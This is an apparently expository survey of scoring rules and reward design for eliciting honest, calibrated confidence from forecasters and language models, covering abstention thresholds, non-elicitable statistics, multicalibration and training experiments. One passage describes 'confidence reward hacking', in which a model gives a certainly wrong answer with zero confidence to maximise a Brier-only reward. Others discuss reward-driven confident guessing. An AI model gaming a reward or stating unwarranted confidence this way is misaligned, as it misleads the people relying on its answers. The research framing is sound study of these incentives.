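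Over-representing one outcome in the training data has the same effect, as it did with long fault searches. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers of medical prediction models often do this deliberately, so that the numbers of sick and healthy patients are closer to equal than in the clinic. If a disease affects 1% of patients, rebalancing the data to half and half multiplies the odds of disease by 99. A model trained on those data with an ordinary proper score will report 0.84 for a patient whose true probability is 5%, provided that sick patients look the same in the training data as in the clinic, and healthy patients do too. Flores and colleagues adjust the odds in the same way for changes in prevalence and for differences in how heavily each error is penalised, which makes it easy to correct for either.

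### Rewards for right answers

Language models often have to give an answer rather than a probability. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then the probability that the answer is right, so the best response is the most probable answer, which is the mode.

The most probable answer may still be probably wrong. Suppose a customer asks in which year a manufacturer stopped making a part, and the model assigns 12% to 1998 and 8% to each of eleven other years. The best response is "1998", although it is 88% likely to be wrong. A model that assigns 99% to 1998 gives the same response.

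The same reward encourages guessing, because "I don't know" gets no reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show formally that declining to answer is never the best response to right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes. They asked a leading open model three times for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading, and they argue that this is why confident falsehoods survive the later stages of training. The formal result shows only that guessing is the best policy under such grading, not how much of the guessing by actual models comes from this incentive.

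A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −L. Answering has an expected reward of p − L(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model's best answer is right. This is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. It is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. In the example of the discontinued part, a penalty of 0.14 is enough to make declining better than answering "1998". An exam that deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer has a threshold of 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess among five options is right.

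The formula is a case of Chow's rule, which gives the best point for a pattern recognition system to refuse to classify an unclear input. Chow described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the version for general costs. If a right answer costs c, a refusal d and a wrong answer e, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below (d − c)/(e − c). Setting c = −1, d = 0 and e = L gives the threshold above. The rule also covers partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.75, the same threshold as for a penalty of 3.

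Under such a reward, the choice to answer or decline shows only whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. This is convenient for the designer of a classifier, because the system can follow the rule without estimating the probability. Someone who wants to know the probability loses information, though less than under the plain right-or-wrong reward, where the model always answers.

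### Averaging over thresholds brings the probability back

Using several thresholds gives a tighter estimate of p than using one. If a model answers when L = 3 and declines when L = 9, p must lie between 0.75 and 0.9. A training reward can use every threshold at once if the model states a confidence q along with its answer. For each threshold t, the grader counts the answer if q is above t and treats it as declined otherwise. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a reward for stated confidence this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

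A threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. Multiplying all the rewards for that threshold by 1 − t keeps them finite and leaves the threshold where it is. A right answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong answer −t, and a declined answer still 0. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 includes a nonzero reward only for those below q. It is

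- q − q²/2 for a right answer
- −q²/2 for a wrong answer.

Doubling these amounts gives 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Each is the correctness reward (1 or 0) minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reaches the same reward by adding a Brier term to an ordinary correctness reward.

A model maximises its expected reward by stating p. At a single threshold t, the expected reward for an answer that counts is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, which is a gain if t is below p and a loss if t is above it. A model that states less than p therefore misses some of the gains, and one that states more than p takes on some of the losses. The argument doesn't require the thresholds to have equal weight, so any positive weights give a strictly proper reward.

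The same argument shows that the model does best by giving its most probable answer, because an answer with a higher p has a larger gain at every threshold it passes. With the uniform weights above, the expected reward for an honestly stated confidence is p².

A proper score on its own lacks this second property. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the reward is just the negative of the Brier score, giving that answer with 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while giving a certainly wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, the maximum. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this "confidence reward hacking". Adding the correctness term removes the incentive, since the best answer then earns 0.36 on average and the wrong one still earns 0. Adding the same term to the logarithmic score is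 not enough, because the best answer earns −0.07 on average and a certainly wrong one with confidence close to 0 still earns almost 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* attributes this failure to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) developed a way of comparing forecasters that includes both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions as special cases. Levinstein explains the result with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose Alice's loss in the rain is 4 without an umbrella and 1 with one, and her loss on a dry day is 2 if she carries it and 0 if she doesn't. She should carry it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. For this decision, it matters only whether her probability is above or below that threshold.

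If Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, she can judge a stated probability by the average loss it would cause across all the decisions she might face. That average is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if she includes every range of thresholds. Conversely, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this kind. Ehm and colleagues, who split quantile penalties into simple bets, describe the same decomposition for probabilities and trace it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish.

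The weights indicate which decisions count most in a score. Equal weights on all thresholds give the Brier score. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. Levinstein uses a house fire as an example of when small probabilities matter. A probability of 0.01 justifies paying far more for insurance than a probability of 0.0001, so a homeowner has reason to prefer something like the logarithmic score in that range. Differences between probabilities below one in a million no longer affect what the homeowner does, but the logarithmic score still emphasises them.

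Some scores are designed to leave out certain thresholds. Flores and colleagues average over a bounded range of thresholds because it may be uncertain how common a disease will be where the model is used. Each possible prevalence corresponds to a different threshold, so bounds on the prevalence give bounds on the thresholds. If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.2, a model with a belief of 0.1 has to report it accurately, but a model with a belief of 0.5 loses nothing by stating 0.9, because no threshold in the range separates 0.5 from 0.9. Such a score is proper but not strictly proper, and a stated probability outside the range shows only which side of the range the belief is on.

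### Unequal penalties that leave the report at p

The workshop wanted to penalise missed failures more than false alarms, but both methods so far have moved the report away from 0.05. Another method is to weight the thresholds unequally. Buja and colleagues recommend concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters for the decision, which is 0.01 if a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One weight from the family they propose is (1 − t)⁹⁸, which falls quickly as t rises, so low thresholds count most. With this weight, the best report is still p, even though the penalty for reporting 0 when the brakes fail is 99 times the penalty for reporting 1 when they hold.

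| Penalty | Cost if the brakes fail after a report of 0 | Cost if they hold after a report of 1 | Best report for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Absolute error, underestimates weighted by 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error, failures weighted by 99 | 99 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Average over thresholds with weight (1 − t)⁹⁸, rescaled | 99 | 1 | 0.05 |

The best report therefore depends on how the two penalties change as the report changes, and the penalties for the two worst errors do not determine it. Raising q slightly lowers the penalty if the event happens and raises it if the event does not. For p to be the best report, the decrease multiplied by p must equal the increase multiplied by 1 − p when q = p. This has to hold for every belief, so at each report q the decrease must be (1 − q)/q times the increase.

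Squared error passes this test. Raising the reported probability of failure, q, lowers the penalty at a rate of 2(1 − q) if a failure occurs and raises it at a rate of 2q if none does. Multiplying the penalty for failures by 99 multiplies only the first rate, so the best report rises. A weight on a threshold multiplies both rates at that report equally, so their ratio stays the same. A designer can therefore make a penalty as lopsided as they like by weighting thresholds without moving the best report, whereas any unequal weighting of the outcomes of a strictly proper score moves it.

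Lopsided threshold weights weaken the incentive to be accurate wherever the weights are small. If the model's belief is 0.5, reporting 0.1 instead raises the expected squared error by 0.16, where the largest possible penalty is 1. Under the weight (1 − t)⁹⁸, the same misreport raises the expected penalty by only about a hundred-thousandth of its largest value. The best report is still 0.5, but training may never get close to it.

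The weights also affect whether a model is more likely to overstate or understate its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* orders several proper rewards by whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. One of them comes from averaging the abstention rewards over thresholds without first multiplying by 1 − t. A right answer then earns q, and a wrong one earns q + log(1 − q). For a belief of 0.6, overstating the confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.038. With the Brier term, either error lowers it by 0.04. A model that reaches the optimum states 0.6 under both rewards, but one that cannot match its confidence exactly to each question loses less expected reward under the averaged one if it errs on the low side.

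## Which statistics can no penalty elicit?

Training a model on squared error can elicit the mean, and training it on the pinball loss can elicit a quantile. People who rely on a model's estimates often want something else, such as how uncertain an estimate is, how bad the worst tenth of cases would be on average, or the longest a repair could take. For each of these, no penalty on a single reported number makes the right answer the best report.

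### A test based on mixtures

Suppose a machine has either fault A or fault B, and a model has a belief about the repair time for each. If it doesn't know which fault the machine has, its belief is a *mixture*, in which each fault's belief counts in proportion to that fault's probability. Let λ be the probability of fault A. An expected penalty is a sum of penalties multiplied by probabilities, so for any report

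expected penalty under the mixture = λ × (expected penalty under A) + (1 − λ) × (expected penalty under B).

Suppose the same report is better than all others under both A and B. Switching to any other report raises both terms on the right, so it also raises the total. The report is therefore better than all others under every mixture of A and B.

It follows that if an elicitable statistic has the same value for two beliefs, it must have that value for every mixture of the two, as Osband showed in 1985. Such a statistic is said to have *convex level sets*. A level set contains all the beliefs for which the statistic has a given value, and it is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The mean has convex level sets, because mixing two beliefs with a mean of 4 hours gives another belief with a mean of 4 hours. Quantiles have them too. If 90% of the probability lies below 10 hours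 under both beliefs, the same is true under any mixture of them.

The variance, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, fails the test. In the workshop, fault A might always take 2 hours and fault B always 10. The variance is then 0 for each fault, but 16 if the two are equally likely. Any penalty that makes 0 the only best report for each fault also makes it the only best report when the model doesn't know which fault it has. The model would then report no uncertainty, although its mean estimate of 6 hours is certain to be wrong by 4.

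*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in the worst share of cases, so it measures how bad the bad cases are. In the fault search, the worst tenth of searches average 33.0 hours. Stretching them tenfold, as before, raises that average to 123.0 hours but leaves the 0.9-quantile at 23.0. Someone who worries about rare disasters will therefore often prefer the shortfall to the quantile.

Expected shortfall fails the same test. The table compares a gamble with a certain loss of 1.

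| Loss | Probability under the gamble | Probability under the certain loss | Probability under an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average of the worst half** | **1** | **1** | **1.125** |

The worst half of the mixture consists of all the losses of 1.5 and three quarters of the losses of 1, so the mixture's shortfall is (0.125 × 1.5 + 0.375 × 1)/0.5 = 1.125. A penalty that elicited the shortfall would have to make 1 the best report for the mixture, which is lower than the true value of 1.125.

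This result created a dilemma in finance, which Brehmer describes. Value-at-risk, a quantile, is elicitable but not *coherent*, which means among other things that spreading money over several investments can raise the measured risk. Economists proposed expected shortfall as a coherent replacement, but it is not elicitable. High expectiles are both coherent and elicitable, so they are one option for someone who needs a single number that responds to the size of extreme losses.

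Passing the test is not always enough for a statistic to be elicitable. Steinwart and colleagues proved in 2014 that it is enough under some further conditions, which Noarov and Roth restate in *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023). The statistic must be continuous, so that very similar beliefs have similar values. It must also be possible to raise or lower the value by changing a belief slightly. The result applies to the class of all beliefs whose probability density has an upper limit. Under these conditions, a statistic with convex level sets has an *identification function*, a function of the report r and the outcome y whose expected value is zero only at the correct report. For the mean, one such function is r − y. An identification function plays the same part as the slope of the penalty in Osband's principle, so integrating it over r gives a penalty that elicits the statistic.

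### The most likely value of a continuous quantity

The mode passes the mixture test. A penalty of 1 for any wrong answer elicits the mode when there are finitely many possible answers and one is more likely than the rest. This penalty doesn't work for a continuous quantity, such as the exact length of a search, because every exact value has probability zero, so every report has an expected penalty of 1.

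A designer can count near misses as hits. Gneiting shows that if the penalty is 0 for a report within c hours of the outcome, the best report is the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. The mode of the exponential belief is 0, where its density is highest. With a tolerance of 1 hour, the best report is 1 hour, and it counts as a hit in 18% of searches. With a tolerance of 0.1 hours, the best report is 0.1 hours, but it counts as a hit in only 2% of searches. As the tolerance shrinks, the best report gets closer to the mode, but hits become so rare that the model has little to learn from.

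Gneiting wrote in his preprint that he did not know whether some other penalty would elicit the mode exactly. In 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that none does. His proof uses beliefs with a very tall peak so narrow that it contains almost no probability. Such a peak determines the mode but hardly affects the expected penalty of any report, and even a very large sample may contain no outcome near it.

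Real quantities seldom have such peaks, which left open whether the result mattered in practice. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, showed that it holds even if the density is continuous and has only one peak. For example, a belief might be spread almost evenly from 0 to 10 hours, with a slight rise towards 3 that makes 3 the mode. Under a penalty that elicits the mode, reporting 3 must then have a lower expected penalty than reporting 7. If the rise is towards 7 instead, reporting 7 must have the lower expected penalty. As the rise shrinks, both beliefs approach the same even spread, under which the two reports must have equal expected penalties.

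The argument works for every interval that contains 3 and 7. Extending the interval's upper end from 10 to 11 hours adds only the outcomes between 10 and 11, so the two reports must also have the same total penalty over those outcomes. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler use this to show that the two reports receive the same penalty for almost every outcome outside the stretch from 3 to 7, and a further step extends this to the outcomes inside it. A penalty that is the same for both reports cannot favour the mode. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues doesn't apply because the mode is not continuous. A tiny change to a nearly flat belief can move it from 3 to 7.

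Language models usually write numbers with a limited number of digits, so a designer can reward an exact match to the nearest hour. The best report is then the most likely whole number of hours. But this depends on the rounding, and rounding to the nearest ten minutes may make a very different answer the best report.

### The worst that could happen

"What is the longest this repair could take?" asks for the maximum of a belief. The maximum also passes the mixture test, since any mixture of two beliefs with a maximum of 10 hours has a maximum of 10 hours. But Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, give a short proof that no penalty elicits the maximum.

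Suppose a repair takes at most 10 hours with fault A and at most 100 with fault B, and let λ now be the probability of fault B. The maximum is 100 whenever λ is above zero. A penalty that elicits the maximum must make 10 the better report at λ = 0 and 100 the better report at λ = 1. But the difference between the two reports' expected penalties is linear in λ, so it crosses zero somewhere between 0 and 1. For any λ above zero but below that crossing, 10 is the better report even though the maximum is 100. If the wrong report is penalised 99 times as heavily under fault B as under fault A, the crossing is at λ = 0.01. A model trained on this penalty would report 10 rather than 100 whenever the probability of fault B was below 1%.

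The proof covers a family of statistics that depend only on extreme outcomes. One is the *tail index*, which describes how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Another measures how strongly two quantities tend to be extreme together, which matters when assessing whether two safeguards could fail at the same time. In a mixture of two beliefs, the one with the heavier tail determines the tail index, however little weight it has.

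Asking for the entire distribution and calculating the maximum from it doesn't solve the problem in practice. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that even under a strictly proper scoring rule, reports with a very different maximum can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. For example, if a model believes a repair will take at most 10 hours but reports a distribution that moves 0.1% of the probability to repairs lasting 10 to 1,000 hours, its expected logarithmic penalty rises by only about 0.001. If the penalty has an upper limit, leaving out a real 0.1% chance of disaster raises the expected penalty by at most 0.1% of that limit.

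An overseer can instead ask for a very high quantile, such as the 0.999-quantile, which a penalty can elicit. Only one outcome in a thousand lies above it, so training a model to report it and checking those reports take many thousands of cases.

### Ratings and other answers from a short list

The straight-line argument also applies to ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" risk. As the belief moves gradually from low to medium risk, the two ratings must have equal expected penalties at some point, and neither is the only best report at that point. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that no penalty can elicit a statistic with finitely many possible values unless the statistic is constant. A penalty can still elicit the most likely of finitely many answers if ties are allowed. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) treats the mode as a set, which contains both answers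 when they are equally likely, and the penalty for a miss then elicits that set.

A tie at the boundary between two ratings does little harm, and the same kind of tie occurs at an abstention threshold. But some ratings can't be elicited even when ties are allowed. Suppose an overseer asks whether a car's brakes will fail and accepts only "confident" or "unsure", where "confident" means a probability of failure below 0.1 or above 0.9. Beliefs of 0.05 and 0.95 both count as confident, but their average, 0.5, counts as unsure. No penalty that depends only on the reported rating and on whether the brakes fail can elicit this two-way rating. A penalty can elicit a three-way rating that splits "confident" into "confident that they will fail" and "confident that they won't" and keeps "unsure".

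### Asking for several numbers at once

The variance becomes elicitable if the model also reports the mean. The variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y, and squared error elicits both of these means. The designer could ask for them and do the subtraction. A penalty can also ask for the variance directly. Let r be the reported mean, s the reported variance, and

L(r, s, y) = (y − r)²/s + log s.

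If the belief has mean m and variance v, the expected penalty for reporting mean r and variance s is (v + (r − m)²)/s + log s. For any positive s, the best r is m. With r = m, the derivative with respect to s is zero at s = v, where the expected penalty is lowest. Apart from constants, this penalty is the logarithmic score for a normal distribution, but the belief need not be normal. The penalty elicits the mean and variance of any belief whose variance is finite and above zero.

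The two reports depend on each other. If the model's reported mean is wrong by 3 hours and the true variance is 16, the best reported variance s is 16 + 3² = 25. Training therefore pushes a model that has not learned the mean well to report more uncertainty than its information supports.

For some years, nobody knew whether a similar method would work for expected shortfall. The mean and variance together can be converted one-to-one into two statistics that are each elicitable, and Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that a statistic that is not elicitable alone can generally be elicited as part of a list only if the list can be converted in this way. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, disproved this by showing that expected shortfall and the quantile at the same level are elicitable together under mild conditions. Their result extends to weighted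 averages of expected shortfalls at several levels, provided the model also reports the quantile at each level.

For the worst tenth of cases, one can build a penalty from the cost

C(r, y) = r + 10(y − r)⁺,

where (y − r)⁺ is again the size of an underestimate, or 0 if there is none. This is the nine-to-one pinball loss plus the outcome itself, so the expected cost is lowest at the 0.9-quantile. Its lowest value is that quantile plus the average distance by which the worst tenth of outcomes exceed it, and this sum is the expected shortfall. If all outcomes are positive, the penalty C(r, y)/s + log s then elicits the quantile as r and the shortfall as s, for the same reason as before. For the fault search, the best reports are 23.0 and 33.0 hours. A model that wrongly reported a quantile of 10 hours would do best to report a shortfall of 46.8.

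The variance and expected shortfall work in the same way because each is the lowest expected value of some penalty, which Frongillo and Kash call a *Bayes risk*. The penalty is squared error for the variance and C for expected shortfall. An overseer can therefore learn either statistic by asking the model for an estimate together with the expected penalty for that estimate. This also explains why both statistics fail the mixture test. A model that is told which fault a machine has can give the best report for that fault, while a model that isn't told must give one report for both faults, so its lowest expected penalty is higher if the two best reports differ.

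Frongillo and Kash define the *elicitation complexity* of a statistic as the smallest number of values a model must report so that a penalty elicits those values and the statistic can be calculated from them. A statistic can fail the mixture test and still have a complexity of 1. The square of the mean is an example. If the possible outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, the squared mean is 1 under certainty of −1 and under certainty of 1, but 0 under their even mixture. No penalty elicits the squared mean, but a penalty can elicit the mean, which can then be squared.

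The definition needs a restriction, because a single number with unlimited digits can encode a whole distribution. For example, alternating the digits of the probabilities 0.25 and 0.80 gives 0.2850. A penalty could decode the number and apply a proper scoring rule, which would give every statistic a complexity of 1. Frongillo and Kash therefore allow only reports that have an identification function. Other researchers use different conditions, such as requiring each reported number to be elicitable by itself and to change continuously as beliefs mix. The complexity of a statistic can depend on which condition is used. The table gives results under such restrictions.

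| Overseer's question | Statistic | Numbers the model must report |
|---|---|---|
| What will the repair time be on average? | Mean | 1 |
| How uncertain is the estimate? | Variance | 2, for example with the mean |
| How long do the worst tenth take on average? | Expected shortfall | 2, for example with the 0.9-quantile |
| Which exact length is most likely? | Mode of a continuous quantity | No finite number is enough |
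| How long could it possibly take? | Maximum, if it has no known limit | No finite number is enough |

The result for the mode comes from *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), and the result for the maximum from Brehmer and Strokorb.

A penalty can use more outcomes instead of requiring the model to report more numbers. If it can depend on two independent repairs with the same distribution, half the squared difference between their lengths equals the variance on average. The squared error between the reported variance and this quantity then elicits the variance with one number. Frongillo and Kash point out that this assumes much more about the information available to the penalty. Training data often contain only one outcome for each exact input.

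### How sure is the model of its probability?

Suppose a model gives a machine a 50% chance of failing this year. It may have enough data on this type of machine to establish that half of them fail. Or it may have no data on which type the machine is, and give equal probability to a type that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time. An overseer would like to tell these cases apart, because in the second, checking the serial number could identify the type and move the estimate to 20% or 80%. Machine learning researchers call uncertainty that comes from randomness in the outcome *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic*. A model could express its epistemic uncertainty with a *second-order belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the probability.

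No penalty based on whether this one machine fails can make the honest second-order belief the single best report. Both models expect a failure with probability 0.5, so any report has the same expected penalty for both. The single best report for one model is therefore also the single best for the other, even though their second-order beliefs differ. The same problem arose with the worn bearing and the bent shaft.

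Several research groups have nevertheless trained networks to report second-order beliefs. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common penalty that takes an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, and averages it over the probabilities in the reported distribution. With such scores, putting all the distribution's weight on its mean never increases the penalty, so training pushes the model to report certainty about the probability. In their example of a coin with unknown bias, if half the tosses were heads, the best report is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.5, whether there were two tosses or two thousand.

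Some designers add a term that penalises reports for being far from an even spread over all probabilities. This prevents false certainty, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the weight the designer gives the term. Bengs and colleagues argue that the data contain no correct second-order belief to compare a report with, whereas repeated coin tosses reveal the probability of heads.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) later tried to rule out a much wider range of penalties, including ones that are proper but not strictly proper. Their theorem for discrete outcomes, such as yes or no, has two cases. The first covers nearly continuous penalties that are lower exactly when the reported second-order belief gives the actual outcome a higher probability on average. The second covers certain penalties that are sometimes lower when that average probability is lower, which can happen when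 a penalty strongly rewards an even spread. They prove a similar theorem for numerical outcomes, and acknowledge that the cases do not cover every penalty.

The first case is too strong as stated. The Brier score of the average reported probability meets its conditions and is proper, because an honest report is always among the best. It is not strictly proper, because every second-order belief with the same average scores equally well. A model trained on this score would therefore have no reason either to lie about its second-order belief or to report it honestly. The conclusion that matters to an overseer still holds, because the argument about the two models with a 50% belief applies to any penalty. When a model answers "70%, give or take 10", a penalty based on the result of that one event can give it a reason to report the 70% honestly, but not the "give or take 10".

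Several outcomes that share the same unknown probability contain information about second-order beliefs. Suppose two machines have the same unknown failure rate and fail independently given that rate. A model that puts all its probability on a rate of 50% gives a probability of 0.25 that both will fail. A model that assigns equal probability to rates of 20% and 80% gives (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34. A proper score on the event that both machines fail distinguishes these two models, although it does not elicit the full second-order belief.

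### Calibration within groups

Overseers who cannot see a model's belief often check its calibration instead, and the mixture test limits these checks too. Calibration also applies to statistics other than probabilities. A model that reports medians is calibrated if the repairs for which it reports 5 hours have a median length of 5 hours. This check pools cases with the same report, which creates a mixture.

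Suppose half of all repairs take exactly 0 hours because the customer misread a gauge, and the other half take exactly 1 hour. A perfect model distinguishes the two kinds, so it reports a variance of 0 for every repair. An auditor who pools all the repairs with a reported variance of 0 finds an actual variance of 0.25 and wrongly concludes that the model is overconfident.

Noarov and Roth generalise this example, which comes from earlier work by Jung and colleagues. They call a statistic *sensible for calibration* if a model that always reports the statistic's true value passes the calibration check on every dataset. They prove that, under essentially the same conditions as Steinwart and colleagues use, a statistic is sensible for calibration if and only if it is elicitable.

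The theorem matters most for *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups that may overlap, such as old machines, diesel engines and machines from one manufacturer. A model that is calibrated overall can still underestimate repair times for old machines and make up for it by overestimating the rest. Multicalibration rules this out for every group. If a statistic is elicitable and its identification function meets some additional smoothness conditions, an algorithm by Noarov and Roth achieves multicalibration approximately. The algorithm repeatedly finds the group and reported value where the reports are furthest off, as measured by the identification function, and shifts those reports. Each shift lowers the average penalty by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end.

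Reporting two numbers helps here as well. If the auditor pools only repairs with the same reported mean and the same reported variance, the perfect model passes, because a mixture of distributions with the same mean and variance also has that mean and variance. Noarov and Roth prove that expected shortfall, which measures how bad the bad cases are, cannot be multicalibrated alone but can be together with the matching quantile. To check a model's expected shortfall for each kind of machine, an auditor should therefore group the cases by both the reported shortfall and the reported quantile.

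*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of examples multicalibration needs to bring the error down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration without groups. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 thus takes about a thousand times as many examples instead of a hundred times. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the list of groups may grow as the target error shrinks, but with a fixed list the rate is again 1/ε². The higher rate also holds for expectiles, and for quantiles if the density of the outcomes is bounded.

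*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for cases that arrive one at a time, even in an order chosen by an adversary. It achieves multicalibration for any elicitable statistic with a sufficiently smooth identification function. The algorithm uses an existing learning method to find groups with errors, so it doesn't have to check every group separately. With a suitable method, the total squared calibration error over T cases grows roughly as the cube root of T, whereas the guarantee for Noarov and Roth's earlier algorithm grew as the square root. For a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these rates give 100 and 1,000 respectively.

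## Do trained language models report what the reward predicts?

Elicitation theory predicts a model's reports only if training reaches the optimum, and a language model can easily fall short of it. The model writes its confidence as text that varies between attempts, and what it learns from one question also changes its replies to others. Experiments on small models (roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters) show how closely stated confidence follows the theory.

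The experiments described here all score a model's confidence in an answer. None trains a model to write a quantity, such as the hours a repair will take, with different penalties for overestimates and underestimates, so they don't test the prediction that the number would settle at a quantile. A direct test would train a model with the nine-to-one pinball loss and check whether 90% of new repairs finish within its estimates, both overall and for each kind of fault.

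### Adding a calibration term to the reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had good reason to be unsure. One version of the model was rewarded only for correct answers. A second version also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and gave its confidence in the answer, and its reward was 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the confidence.

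Wu and colleagues derived the same reward by averaging over abstention thresholds and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested the model on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems.

Both teams measured *calibration error*. In its basic form, this is the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy, computed within groups of answers with similar confidence and then averaged across the groups. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

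| Experiment and test | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness reward minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, HotpotQA | 40%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.37 | 62%, 0.03 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mathematics | 56%, 0.39 | 73%, 0.26 | 73%, 0.10 |
| Wu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 47%, 0.45 | 61%, 0.30 | 62%, 0.08 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | 29%, 0.63 | 36%, 0.56 | 40%, 0.18 |

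The Brier term reduced calibration error a lot, with almost no loss of accuracy. This agrees with the theory, since the combined reward still favours the answer most likely to be right. The theory doesn't predict confidence under the correctness reward alone. The HotpotQA model trained this way stated a confidence between 90% and 100% almost every time.

On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21 when the reward included the Brier term. A model with the same 62% accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score 0.24. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering the average confidence, and only a small part required distinguishing between questions. The BeyondAIME result is stronger, because the trained model scored 0.16, while a model of equal accuracy that always stated the same confidence would score 0.24.

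The HotpotQA researchers also checked how much of the gain came from the written analysis. When they told the calibrated model to skip it, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore reduced calibration error much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did.

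The size of the effect varied between models. The Brier term reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, another open model, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, which is still far from the calibrated optimum.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Training on one kind of question does not directly reward calibration on another. On six datasets not used to train the HotpotQA models, the average calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. Some calibration from the Brier training carried over, but the model was much less well calibrated on these datasets than on HotpotQA.

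On CommonsenseQA, one of the six datasets, the correctness-only model appeared well calibrated simply because it is highly confident about everything and the models got about 90% of the questions right.

The researchers also asked the same question several times and added up the confidence given to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. For the model trained with the Brier term, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above it on other datasets. The model could thus report high confidence in two contradictory answers, which is inconsistent with any single set of probabilities.

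Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and it got only 6% of them right. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before the mathematics training to 0.46 afterwards, and the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. However, the model's stated confidences were still far too high. Its Brier score was 0.34, whereas stating 6% every time would have scored about 0.06.

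### Thresholds in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method. For each training question, they picked an abstention threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

After 60 training steps, the model had not learned to use the threshold in the prompt. It declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy training.

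A more specific possible explanation is the size of the penalties. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 but 99 points at t = 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that has not yet learned to use the threshold therefore does best by declining every question unless it is certain of the answer. Although the intended policy maximises the reward, training first pushes the model towards declining. The reward for stated confidence avoids this problem because its penalties are bounded and it covers all thresholds at once.

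### Confidence in single steps

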